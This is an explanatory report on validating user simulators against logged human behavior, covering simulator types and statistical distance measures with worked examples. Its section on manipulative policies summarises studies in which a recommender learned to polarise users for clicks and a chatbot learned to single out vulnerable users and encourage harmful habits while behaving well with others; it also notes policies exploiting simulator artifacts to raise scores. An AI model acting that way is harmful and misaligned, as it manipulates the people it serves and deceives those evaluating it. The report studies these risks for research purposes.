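# Validating user simulators against logged human behavior

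## What is a user simulator, and what does it mean to validate one?

A user simulator is a program that stands in for a person while developers build or test an interactive system such as a search engine, a recommender or a chatbot. It takes the interaction so far and produces the user's next step, such as a click, a query, a typed reply or the decision to leave. User simulation entered information retrieval research in the 1970s and dialogue research a few decades later (Bernard and Balog, 2024, *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*).

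Experiments with real people are slow and expensive, and nobody can rerun one exactly, because people learn and tire. Researchers can rerun a fixed collection of recorded queries as often as they like, but the collection cannot react to what the system does. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, argue for simulators because they can be rerun and can also react to the system. But every result then depends on the simulated users behaving like real ones. Validation means checking whether they do, usually against a log of what real users did with a running system.

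### Kinds of simulator

Dialogue researchers long wrote their simulated users as sets of rules. The best-known design is the agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) built for a tourist information service in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The simulated caller has a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and a list of facts to obtain, such as the bar's name and phone number. The program turns these into a stack of statements and questions, called the agenda, and the caller speaks by taking one or more items off the top. If the system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about price, the program adds an answer about price to the stack and puts a correction above it. The caller then gives the correction first and answers the question about price a turn later.

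A click model is much narrower and predicts only which results on a ranked page a user will click. One common form multiplies two probabilities: that the user looks at a given position, and that the user finds the result there appealing after seeing it. If 40% of users look at the fourth result and half of those find it worth opening, the model predicts a click 20% of the time. Both probabilities are easy to interpret, and Balog and Zhai prefer interpretable models like this for evaluation, even when a neural network would fit the data better.

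Simulated recommender users that are learned from data make the opposite trade-off. A network takes a shopper's past views and purchases together with a candidate product, and returns the probability of a click. This is useful because, as *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022) explains, a log holds each person's response to only a small part of the catalog, while a recommender that learns by trial and error may need a response to any item. The network predicts the missing responses, but they are not missing at random, because an earlier recommender decided which items people saw.

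The newest simulators are language models. In iEvaLM, a system that Balog and Zhai describe, ChatGPT receives a persona built from items in an existing dataset, reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message. It may state a preference, comment on a recommendation, or end the conversation once the target item appears. Naous and colleagues instead trained their simulators on real conversations between people and assistants. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users. Prompted models tend to be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found this excessive cooperation, along with little of the frustration or ambiguity that people bring. As a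 result, agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

### What the simulator replaces

Each of these programs takes the user's place in a session, or trajectory, which is one complete interaction between a user and a system. The system's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses what to say or show next. The user's response function is the probability of each possible user action given the session so far. Some papers call this a policy too. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), for example, defines a user simulator as a stochastic policy. Below, "policy" always refers to the system's policy.

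Write $u_t$ for the user's action at turn $t$, $a_t$ for the system's action that follows, and $h_t$ for everything before turn $t$, including whatever the screen showed at the start. The probability of a whole session of $T$ turns is then

$$P_\pi(\text{session}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(u_t \mid h_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid h_t, u_t).$$

On a hypothetical video site, a user searches for a comedy (probability 0.3), the site offers a certain film (0.8), the user plays it (0.5), and the site queues the sequel without asking (0.1). The probability of this session is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.012. If a redesign raises the probability of queuing the sequel to 0.9, the session's probability rises to 0.108, although nothing about the user has changed.

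A simulator replaces only the first factor, $P(u_t \mid h_t)$, with an estimate. The second factor does not need to be estimated, because the developer can run the system, or any alternative to it, against the simulated user. The log, however, comes only from the logging policy, which is the policy that was running when the site recorded its users. On the video site, that policy queued the sequel one time in ten, so the log contains little data on what people do next when that happens, and the redesign queues the sequel constantly. Coverage refers to whether the log contains the histories that a new policy would produce.

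The response function also averages over people. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked the same three articles on student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. A simulator fitted to clicks has to treat them as the same kind of user until the system shows them something they respond to differently, such as an article on federal politics. If the logging policy never showed such an article, no amount of data from it can be used to distinguish them.

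### Three claims called "valid"

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated searchers, finds little shared understanding of what makes a simulator good. This is partly because people use "valid" for three different claims.

Validating a user simulator can mean checking that it reproduces the log. When the simulator runs with the logging policy, its sessions should look like the recorded ones, with similar query lengths, clicks, dwell times and numbers of turns. This is fidelity under the logging policy, and it can be scored in many ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) observes that most work compares individual responses or features such as vocabulary and style. It instead groups behaviors into clusters to compare whole populations.

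Another standard is that the simulator ranks systems correctly, so if real users do better with system B than with system A, simulated users should too. Bernard and Balog think this ranking validity is too weak by itself. In their example, real users succeed 10% of the time with A and 20% with B. One simulator predicts rates of 5% and 80%, and another predicts 15% and 25%. Both rank the systems correctly, but only the second is useful for estimating the size of the improvement. Bernard and Balog propose requiring the simulated score to fall within a chosen margin of the real one.

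The most demanding claim is that the simulator predicts how people will respond to a new policy. This requires the estimated response function to be right on histories that the log may barely contain. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark of simulated shoppers, shows that a simulator can rank two policies correctly and still be far off on the size of the difference between them. It took two ranking policies that an online shop had already compared on real customers, ran both in each of eight simulators, and measured how much of the real difference in click-through rate each simulator reproduced. The closest simulator predicted 0.713 times the real difference. GPT-6-Sol, a general-purpose model, predicted 1.576 times the real difference, and Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, predicted 0.004 times. All eight ratios are positive, so every simulator picked the right winner. With a single pair of policies,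 that is thin evidence of ranking validity, but for most of the simulators the ratios are rather good evidence against trusting the size of the predicted effect.

A simulator with the correct response function on every possible history would satisfy all three claims, but a simulator can satisfy one of them without having that function. For example, a simulated user who clicks twice as often as real people, on everything, fails against the log but may still rank two recommenders correctly. Bernard and Balog looked for such mismatches with simulators built from five dialogue datasets. They ranked the simulators by how closely their behavior resembled a reference population and then by how closely they matched its success rate, and the two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. In one case, the simulator that behaved more like the reference users missed their success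 rate by 80 percentage points, while a less similar one missed by 20. The study is small, and it determined which dialogues were successes by a formula with somewhat arbitrary weights rather than by asking the users. Still, it shows that even in a simple setting, the simulator that does better on one claim can do worse on another.

### Which use needs which claim

Someone choosing between two search engines mostly needs ranking validity. Balog and Zhai stress that a simulator has to meet a lower standard to compare systems than to measure how useful a system actually is. Someone publishing a success rate also needs the rate itself to be accurate, and it often is not. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of the humans. On tasks where they succeeded with 60%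 of simulated users, they succeeded with 39% of the humans. The second group of tasks was easier with both kinds of user, but the difference in success rates was 60 points with simulated users and only about 8 with humans.

Bernard and Balog hold that a simulator used for training should resemble real users as closely as possible, and they estimate the resemblance from past dialogues. But those dialogues were collected under particular policies, and training changes the policy. The estimate is relevant to the early rounds of training and becomes less informative as the system moves away from what the log recorded. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), an industry view, similarly argues that evaluating a new recommender directly from old logs has reasonable power only if the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data.

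A crude simulator can be enough to train a working dialogue system. Schatzmann and colleagues had no dialogue data for their domain and set the simulator's probabilities by hand, yet when 40 people tried the trained system, 145 of 160 conversations ended with a correct venue. The reward was 20 points for completing the task, minus one for every turn, which probably left a policy little to gain from oddities in the simulated caller. Other rewards give a policy more to gain from them. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, warns that a simulator may improve a recommender's scores while misrepresenting real users, for example by giving away the target item or by rewarding policies that exploit simulator artifacts. These artifacts are responses that result from how the simulator was built and that real users would not give. Better scores after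 training therefore do not validate the simulator. When *SimRec* (2026), which trains a shopping recommender on simulated interaction, replaced one language-model user with another, the share of cases with the right product ranked first fell by 1.66 percentage points. The comparison does not show which of the two behaves more like a shopper.

Researchers who study incentives to manipulate rely most heavily on predicting how users will behave under a new policy. The policies they study push users into situations that an ordinary system seldom creates, and the researchers need to know how users would react. A plausible simulator is enough for the more modest goal of showing that a learning system would exploit a weakness if users had it, but estimating how much real people would be affected requires an accurate one.

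### Manipulative policies

In this report, a manipulative policy is one that gains reward by changing what users believe, want or do in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment. Others define manipulation differently. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper finds hard cases on each axis. For example, a program that orders math exercises would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe, and a true remark about recent plane crashes can be used to keep someone off a flight.

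*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats the process as what matters most. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the listener can weigh, while manipulation bypasses that judgment, which the paper argues wrongs the person even if nothing bad follows. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and prohibits such techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The working definition above follows Akbulut and colleagues on process. It adds the incentive, because in simulation the reward depends on what the simulated user does, and leaves out intent, for which Carroll and colleagues say there is no agreed measure.

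The recommender case comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their system makes 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward from clicks. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing items and a 10% chance of clicking the others. Seeing content from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click their own side's content later, up to a ceiling of 75%. The trained recommender first inferred which side a user was on. Then, for roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles to harden their preferences, which reduced likely clicks at first but earned clicks later. It used some version of this strategy on every simulated user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. It draws on published findings about social media,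 but its numbers were not taken from logs.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model as a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it because they rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the users were open to this, the chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their backgrounds and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Those cues may have been easier to read than real users' would be, because a second language model wrote the backgrounds under instructions to imply that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general, but argue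 that it is plausible for certain minorities of users.

Both experiments are informative about what a learning system does with exploitable users, but in both, the existence of such users was an assumption. Even a simulator that reproduced an ordinary log perfectly would not confirm that assumption, because the logging policy may never have tried to exploit users. Developers can compare the simulator's statistics with the log, train classifiers to spot simulated sessions, check how the simulator ranks systems, test it on policies it was not fitted to, or run experiments with people. Which claims does each of these methods support?

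## How are simulated and logged behavior compared statistically?

To compare a simulator with a log, a researcher measures how much a group of simulated sessions differs from a group of logged ones. The researcher chooses features of a session, such as its length or how the user ended it, and works out how often each value occurs in each group. A formula then turns the two sets of frequencies into a single number, the distance between them. Two groups of real users also differ from each other, so the researcher computes the distance between two such groups as a baseline.

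### Choosing what to count

For search engines, common features are query length, how far down the page people click, how long they stay on a document and when they stop searching. For dialogue systems, Balog and Zhai list the number of turns, the ratio of user actions to system actions, the success rate, and how often users supply a fact when the system asks for it. Many studies also count dialogue acts, the functions of utterances, such as requesting, confirming or thanking.

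These features all describe groups of sessions, but researchers can also check individual predictions. *Sim4IA-Bench*, for example, withholds the last query of a real search session and scores simulators on how closely their guesses resemble it. This is a good way to find simulators that ignore context, but it can give a less realistic simulator a higher score. Suppose that when a phone system mishears, 60% of callers repeat themselves and 40% hang up. A simulator that always repeats itself predicts the right action 60% of the time. A simulator that repeats itself in 60% of cases and hangs up in 40%, as callers do, is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it would score better in a comparison of distributions.

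Simulators built from language models often lack this kind of variety. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) measured it with entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to film $i$. Entropy is zero if everyone mentions the same film and grows as mentions spread over more films. On data from the review site IMDB, people scored 12.61, and simulators built on older OpenAI models scored between 4.79 and 10.79. The simulators scored higher when their prompts included a real user's past reviews than when they included only a title and surname. But entropy doesn't depend on which films are mentioned, so a simulator could match the human score exactly without mentioning any of the same films.

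The same study shows why the choice of baseline matters. People scored 11.73 on Reddit but only 9.71 in ReDial, a set of conversations between paid crowd workers. The best simulator on IMDB showed much less variety than IMDB's reviewers but more than the people in ReDial.

### Distances between categories

Suppose an online shop sorts its chat sessions into three types. Of its real customers, 50% ask one question and leave, 30% ask follow-up questions, and 20% complain. Of its simulated customers, 80% ask one question, 20% ask follow-up questions, and nobody complains. Write $P$ for the real shares and $Q$ for the simulated ones. Total variation adds up the differences and halves the sum:

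$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12(0.3+0.1+0.2)=0.30.$$

This means 30% of the simulated customers would have to switch type for the two groups to match. Total variation is easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish a type that is missing from one that is only underrepresented. It would also be 0.30 if the simulated shares were 80%, 15% and 5%, even though every type would then be present.

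The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is much more sensitive to missing types:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence takes the logarithm of each type's share in the first group divided by its share in the second, then averages over the first group. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order of the groups affects the result. KL(simulated‖real) is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.295 nats, and complaints contribute nothing because no simulated customer complains. KL(real‖simulated) is infinite because its term for complaints is 0.2 ln(0.2/0).

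An infinite value means that real users do something to which the simulator assigns zero probability. If that behavior is complaining, a system trained on simulated sessions would never encounter a complaint, however many sessions were run. In a small sample, though, a behavior can be absent by chance. A simulator that complains in 1% of sessions has a 37% chance of producing no complaints in 100 sessions.

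Researchers often avoid infinite values by smoothing, which gives every type some minimum probability. The result then depends heavily on that minimum. If one simulated customer in a thousand complained, and the follow-up type's share fell by the same amount, KL(real‖simulated) would be about 0.95 nats. At one in a million it would be about 2.33 nats, although the shop would see almost no simulated complaints in either case.

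The other direction, KL(simulated‖real), becomes infinite if even 1% of simulated customers do something that no real customer does. So KL(real‖simulated) is the direction to use for finding real behavior that is missing from the simulation, and KL(simulated‖real) is the one for finding simulator artifacts.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each group with an even mixture of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

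$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

In the shop, the mixture is 65%, 25% and 10%. The real customers' distribution is about 0.062 nats from the mixture and the simulated customers' is about 0.121, so the JS divergence, which is the average of the two, is about 0.092. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when the two groups have no behavior in common.

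Because the JS divergence is bounded, it can be small even when a simulator omits a small group of users. In one version of the chatbot experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, only 2% of users were open to manipulation. If a simulator left out 2% of users entirely and matched the rest perfectly, the JS divergence would be only about 0.007 nats, while KL(real‖simulated) would be infinite.

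### Distances between lengths, times and whole sessions

The measures above ignore order, so they treat a session of 11 turns as no closer to one of 10 turns than a session of 100. For features with an order, researchers can compare cumulative distributions. Write $F_P(x)$ for the share of real sessions with a value of at most $x$, and $F_Q(x)$ for the simulated share. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

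$$D_{KS}=\max_x|F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|.$$

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated session lengths. If half of real users but only 20% of simulated users have left by turn five, the statistic is at least 0.30. It doesn't measure how much longer or shorter the simulated sessions are. If every real session lasts 10 turns, the statistic is 1 whether every simulated session lasts 11 turns or 100. It is also less sensitive to differences among unusually short or long sessions, because both cumulative distributions are close to 0 or 1 there.

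The Wasserstein distance does take account of how far apart the values are. It is the smallest average change that would turn one distribution into the other, and for a single feature it equals the area between the two curves:

$$W_1=\int|F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|\,dx.$$

In the last example, the measure is 1 turn in the first case and 90 in the second. But a difference that affects few users barely changes it. If 1% of real users leave at turn 3 and their simulated counterparts stay until turn 10, the measure increases by only 0.07 turns. It also requires a meaningful distance between values, and no one knows how to convert a complaint into a number of turns.

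Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole sessions if the researcher supplies a kernel, which is a function $k$ that scores how similar two sessions are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two real sessions drawn at random, and $y$ and $y'$ are two simulated ones. If the groups behave alike, a real session is, on average, as similar to a simulated one as to another real one, and the result is zero. MMD's sensitivity depends on the kernel. If the kernel scores nearly all sessions as similar, MMD mostly detects differences in averages. If it scores nearly all of them as dissimilar, MMD needs a very large sample to detect any difference.

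The Fréchet distance also works on whole sessions, once a model has turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It summarizes each group by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right).$$

This distance compares only means and covariances, so it can't detect any other difference. If half of real sessions last 8 turns and half last 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. Simulated sessions that form a single cluster around 10 turns with the same mean and standard deviation would be at a distance of zero from the real sessions, even though the real sessions form two separate groups.

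### The first comparisons in dialogue research

In the early 2000s, developers tested few simulators against real dialogues. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared three simulators with 697 dialogues from the DARPA Communicator project, in which people booked flights, hotels and cars by talking to one of four systems. The simplest simulator, a bigram model, chose the caller's next action from the system's last action alone. The Levin model allowed only the kinds of answer expected for each question, and the Pietquin model added a goal for the caller.

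The researchers did not have the four original systems, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. This substitution could make simulated dialogues differ from real ones even if the simulator were perfect. To allow for that difference, they measured each feature separately for the four real systems and used the spread as the target range. This baseline is more generous than one based on comparing two halves of a single log, because it includes differences that the systems cause.

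Simple counts were enough to tell the simulated dialogues from the real ones. The bigram model missed the range badly, with callers who talked too much and cooperated too little, and dialogues that ended too early. The other two models came within range on average dialogue length, but their lengths varied too little. Their callers also reached their goals more often than real callers and took longer to reach them, perhaps because real callers hang up when progress is slow. Some real callers asked for things the systems could not understand, such as a window seat, but simulated callers did so far too rarely.

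Schatzmann, Georgila and Young measured many features because a simulator can trivially match any single one. For example, if real dialogues last $n$ turns on average, a simulator that always hangs up after turn $n$ matches the average length exactly, but its turns may still be nonsense. They warned that even a simulator that matched every feature might be unrealistic.

In *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, Jason Williams (2007) sought a single number for rating simulators, and defined a good simulator as one that predicts how well a system will perform. The system's designer scores every dialogue, and the researcher compares the scores of real and simulated dialogues. Williams tested the method on an AT&T voice dialer that connected callers to about 30,000 employees. A correct transfer earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each system turn deducted one point.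 A hang-up after the first turn deducted another five.

Williams adapted a statistic from Cramér and von Mises. If $x_1,\dots,x_{N_0}$ are the scores of the real dialogues, the distance is

$$D=\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\bigl(F_0(x_i)-F_1(x_i)\bigr)^2},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{12N_0}{4N_0^2-1}}.$$

$F_0$ and $F_1$ are the shares of real and simulated dialogues that score below a given value, counting ties as half, and $\alpha$ scales the result to run from 0 to 1. This measure combines the gaps between $F_0$ and $F_1$ at the score of every real dialogue, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses only the largest gap.

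The data were 468 calls from 40 people, split so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test group. Each set of calls was scored against the test calls, with lower scores meaning a closer match. A simulated caller who was always patient and cooperative scored 0.36 with error-free speech recognition and 0.20 with realistic recognition errors. A simulated caller fitted to the training calls scored 0.21 without the errors and 0.067 with them. The best simulator therefore matched the test calls more closely than the real training calls did, which scored 0.098. With so few callers, two real groups can differ by about 0.1, so this result does not show that the simulator is more realistic than people, and the comparison cannot detect flaws in the simulator smaller than that.

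Williams also used artificial data to work out how far apart two simulators' scores must be for their order to be reliable. With 100 real dialogues and 1,000 simulated ones from each simulator, a difference of 0.09 gives the right order 95% of the time. The required difference rises to 0.12 with 50 real dialogues and falls to 0.04 with 1,000. By this standard, the difference between scores of 0.20 and 0.21 is too small to rank two simulators reliably.

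A single score merges different experiences. A wrong transfer after four system turns and a call that the user abandons after nineteen both score −24. Williams accepts this because the designer chose the weights, which is reasonable for predicting performance but less so for checking whether simulated callers behave realistically. The method also needs real dialogues from the system under evaluation. Williams concedes that claims about a new system are not strictly justified, but expects a simulator that predicts one system well to probably predict another well too. A longer journal version, *Evaluating user simulations with the Cramér–von Mises divergence*, appeared in 2008.

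When *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012) was published, dialogue researchers had many measures but no standard one. The survey lists eight requirements for a good measure, some of which conflict. A simulator should fit the log, but it should also produce plausible dialogues that the log does not contain. Pietquin and Hastie point out that KL divergence and scores for predicting individual responses both penalize such dialogues. They also object that measures computed turn by turn ignore the order of events. For example, a simulated caller could thank the system before requesting anything and still match the number of thanks in the log.

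Perplexity, another measure in the survey, does take order into account, because it uses the probability $p(x_i)$ that the simulator gives to each whole sequence of user actions in a set of real dialogues:

$$\mathrm{PP}=2^{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log_2 p(x_i)}.$$

Lower perplexity is better. With enough data, perplexity ranks simulators in the same order as KL(real‖simulated) over whole sequences. It is therefore just as sensitive to real behavior that the simulator fails to reproduce, and it becomes infinite if the simulator assigns zero probability to even one real dialogue. Researchers can calculate it only if the simulator outputs probabilities, which many commercial language models do not.

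### Comparing language models with chatbot users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a log of conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a public website. They gave 24 simulators a language model's summary of what each user wanted, and each simulator then played the user in conversation with an assistant. The standard prompt included a reminder that people make typos, tend to be lazy and do not explain everything at the start.

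Another language model then described each user's behavior on six facets. Four cover the whole conversation: how the user makes requests, how they respond to answers, what background they provide, and their communication style. The other two classify each message by its dialogue acts. One uses the DAMSL scheme, which describes what a message is for and how it relates to earlier ones. The other uses twelve fixed labels, such as "inform" and "thank," adapted from the SGD dataset. The model was instructed to leave out task-specific words so that the descriptions would reflect behavior rather than topic.

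The researchers joined the six descriptions of each conversation and turned them into one embedding. They grouped the real and simulated embeddings into 500 clusters of similar behavior and counted how many real and simulated conversations fell into each. The calculation is then the same as in the shop example, with 500 clusters instead of three types of customer. For a baseline, they paired each real conversation with one from a different user who had a similar goal.

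On coding, the baseline JS divergence was 0.028. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, with two others within 0.002 of it, and the worst scored 0.608. On writing, the baseline was 0.020, and the simulators' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.660, which is close to the maximum of 0.693. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real conversations, had the best writing score, 0.411. But its training data and the test data both came from WildChat and overlapped, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.466 is a safer estimate of how well a simulator can do on writing.

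Larger models were not reliably better. Llama-3.1-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B on both tasks. On writing, where lower scores are better, a small Qwen model scored 0.557 before being trained as an assistant and 0.609 after. That training may make a model worse at imitating users, although one pair of models on one task is weak evidence. Many simulators also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, with JS divergences below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons between simulators.

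The table gives JS divergences on coding for each facet.

| Facet | Two groups of real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.229 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.408 |
| Background provided | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
| DAMSL dialogue acts | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| SGD dialogue acts | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.505 |
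| All six together | 0.028 | 0.246 | 0.349 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's requests are much like people's, but their style is very different. It missed clusters of terse, businesslike messages and blunt commands, and added clusters full of greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. On the SGD labels, two groups of real users differ by 0.321, so a difference of 0.505 is less alarming there than it would be on any other facet. Many of these label lists are almost identical, and the clustering may be dividing them somewhat arbitrarily.

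The last row of the table probably understates the gap. Style is one of the six facets in the combined descriptions, so if clustering lost no information, the combined score would be at least as high as the score for style alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is less than half the style score, so clustering the combined descriptions must have lost much of the difference between real and simulated users.

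Mehri and colleagues also report KL divergences, but these are poor evidence about missing behavior. They smoothed the distributions to keep the values finite, and the smoothing seems to have had a large effect. Without smoothing, the JS divergence cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the KL divergences are 0.260 and 0.256, so the limit would be 0.129, but the reported JS divergence is 0.246.

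The simulators may not be responsible for the whole gap. The real users were talking to ChatGPT, while the simulated users were talking to a Qwen model, so the study does not strictly measure fidelity under the logging policy. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young had the same problem with their substitute booking system, but here the baseline does not account for it, because both groups of real users had talked to ChatGPT. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and that a summary of a user's goal leaves out context the user had. These two limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap almost nine times the baseline, but how much they contribute is unknown.

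Mixing simulators slightly narrowed the gap between simulated and logged behavior. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the score from 0.246 to 0.226, because each model shows some behaviors that the other lacks. This made the simulated population more realistic as a whole, but did not make any individual simulated user more realistic.

### How the representation changes the result

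Mehri and colleagues repeated the comparison on the raw text of the conversations instead of the behavioral descriptions, and most of the gap on coding disappeared. The score fell from 0.248 to 0.054 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.427 to 0.042 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which reversed their ranking. The researchers attribute the low raw-text scores to shared words and topics, which is plausible because every simulator received its goal from a real conversation.

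Later choices mattered much less. Changing the embedding model, the clustering method or the number of clusters barely altered the ranking of the simulators. A simple classifier could also separate real from simulated embeddings. Fifteen graduate students were shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, and they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters group similar descriptions together, but it doesn't show that the descriptions record the right things. None of the six facets covers whether a user came to believe something false because the assistant said it, so a simulator could get that completely wrong without lowering its score.

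### Features that match only one at a time

A simulator can match every feature separately and still combine them wrongly. Suppose 40% of real calls are short and succeed, 40% are long and fail, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. In the simulator, 40% of calls are short and fail, 40% are long and succeed, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Half the calls are short and half succeed in both datasets, so any distance computed on length alone or success alone is zero. The total variation distance over the four combinations is 0.60.

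Schatzmann, Georgila and Young suspected a pattern like this in their own data. They thought a small group of expert callers finished quickly and successfully, while a large group of novices had long, error-filled calls that failed. Their simulators did not distinguish novices from experts, so they could not reproduce the link between call length and failure.

The number of feature combinations grows too fast for researchers to remedy this by comparing all the features jointly. Ten features with five values each have almost 10 million combinations, and the Communicator data had 697 dialogues. Researchers therefore have to compress sessions into clusters, embeddings or a single score, and the distance between simulated and logged sessions then doesn't reflect any differences that the compression discards.

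### Differences and sample sizes

Researchers often add a significance test, which calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance if both groups came from the same population. The result depends on the number of sessions as well as the size of the difference. If 50% of real users and 30% of simulated users complain, the difference is not significant with 20 sessions from each group. With 100,000 sessions from each group, even a difference between 50% and 51% is highly significant, though hardly any developer would care about it. A nonsignificant result is therefore evidence of a match only if the test had enough data to detect a difference worth caring about. It is more informative to set an acceptable distance in advance and check whether the whole margin of error falls below it.

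That margin should reflect the number of people as well as the number of sessions. The 468 calls to the AT&T dialer came from 40 callers, and someone who hangs up early once will probably do it again. Williams's thresholds come from independently drawn scores, so they are probably too optimistic for real calls.

The distances also depend on sample size. If two samples of $n$ conversations come from the same population and spread over $k$ clusters, chance produces a JS divergence of roughly $k/4n$ nats. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations per sample, that is 0.025, so the baselines of 0.028 and 0.020 are about what sampling noise would produce. With 500 conversations per sample, two samples of the same users would have a divergence of 0.25 or more, as far apart as Gemini 3.1 Pro was from real people on coding. A baseline is only useful if it has the same number of conversations and clusters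 as the comparison with the simulator.

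## Can a classifier tell simulated sessions from real ones, and what does its verdict mean?

A distance between simulated and logged sessions reflects only the features that a researcher chose to count. A classifier trained on examples of both kinds of session can instead learn whatever differences help to separate them. Researchers call such a classifier a discriminator. If it can sort sessions it wasn't trained on, the two groups differ in some way, though the difference may not matter.

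### How the test works

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in five steps. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 real sessions and 1,000 simulated ones. She labels each session as real or simulated, then shuffles them all and sets 400 aside for testing. She trains a classifier on the other 1,600. She then counts how many of the 400 test sessions the classifier labels correctly, and calculates how often chance alone would produce an accuracy at least that high.

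If simulated and real sessions followed the same distribution, the classifier could only guess at each label. Its accuracy over $n$ test sessions would average 1/2, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 400 sessions, the standard deviation is 0.025, so accuracy would exceed about 54.1% less than 5% of the time.

The test sessions have to be separate from the training sessions because a flexible classifier can memorize its training data. They should also come from different people. Otherwise the classifier might recognize a customer's spelling from a training session and score above chance even if the simulator were perfect.

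If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the chance that the test detects a difference is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With a true accuracy of 55% and $\alpha$ at 5%, this chance is 26% for 100 test sessions, 64% for 400 and 94% for 1,000. Setting aside more sessions for testing helps, but it leaves fewer for training, which tends to lower $\epsilon$. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. It adds that accuracy is a weak statistic because it is discrete: each label is simply right or wrong.

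### Converting accuracy into a distance

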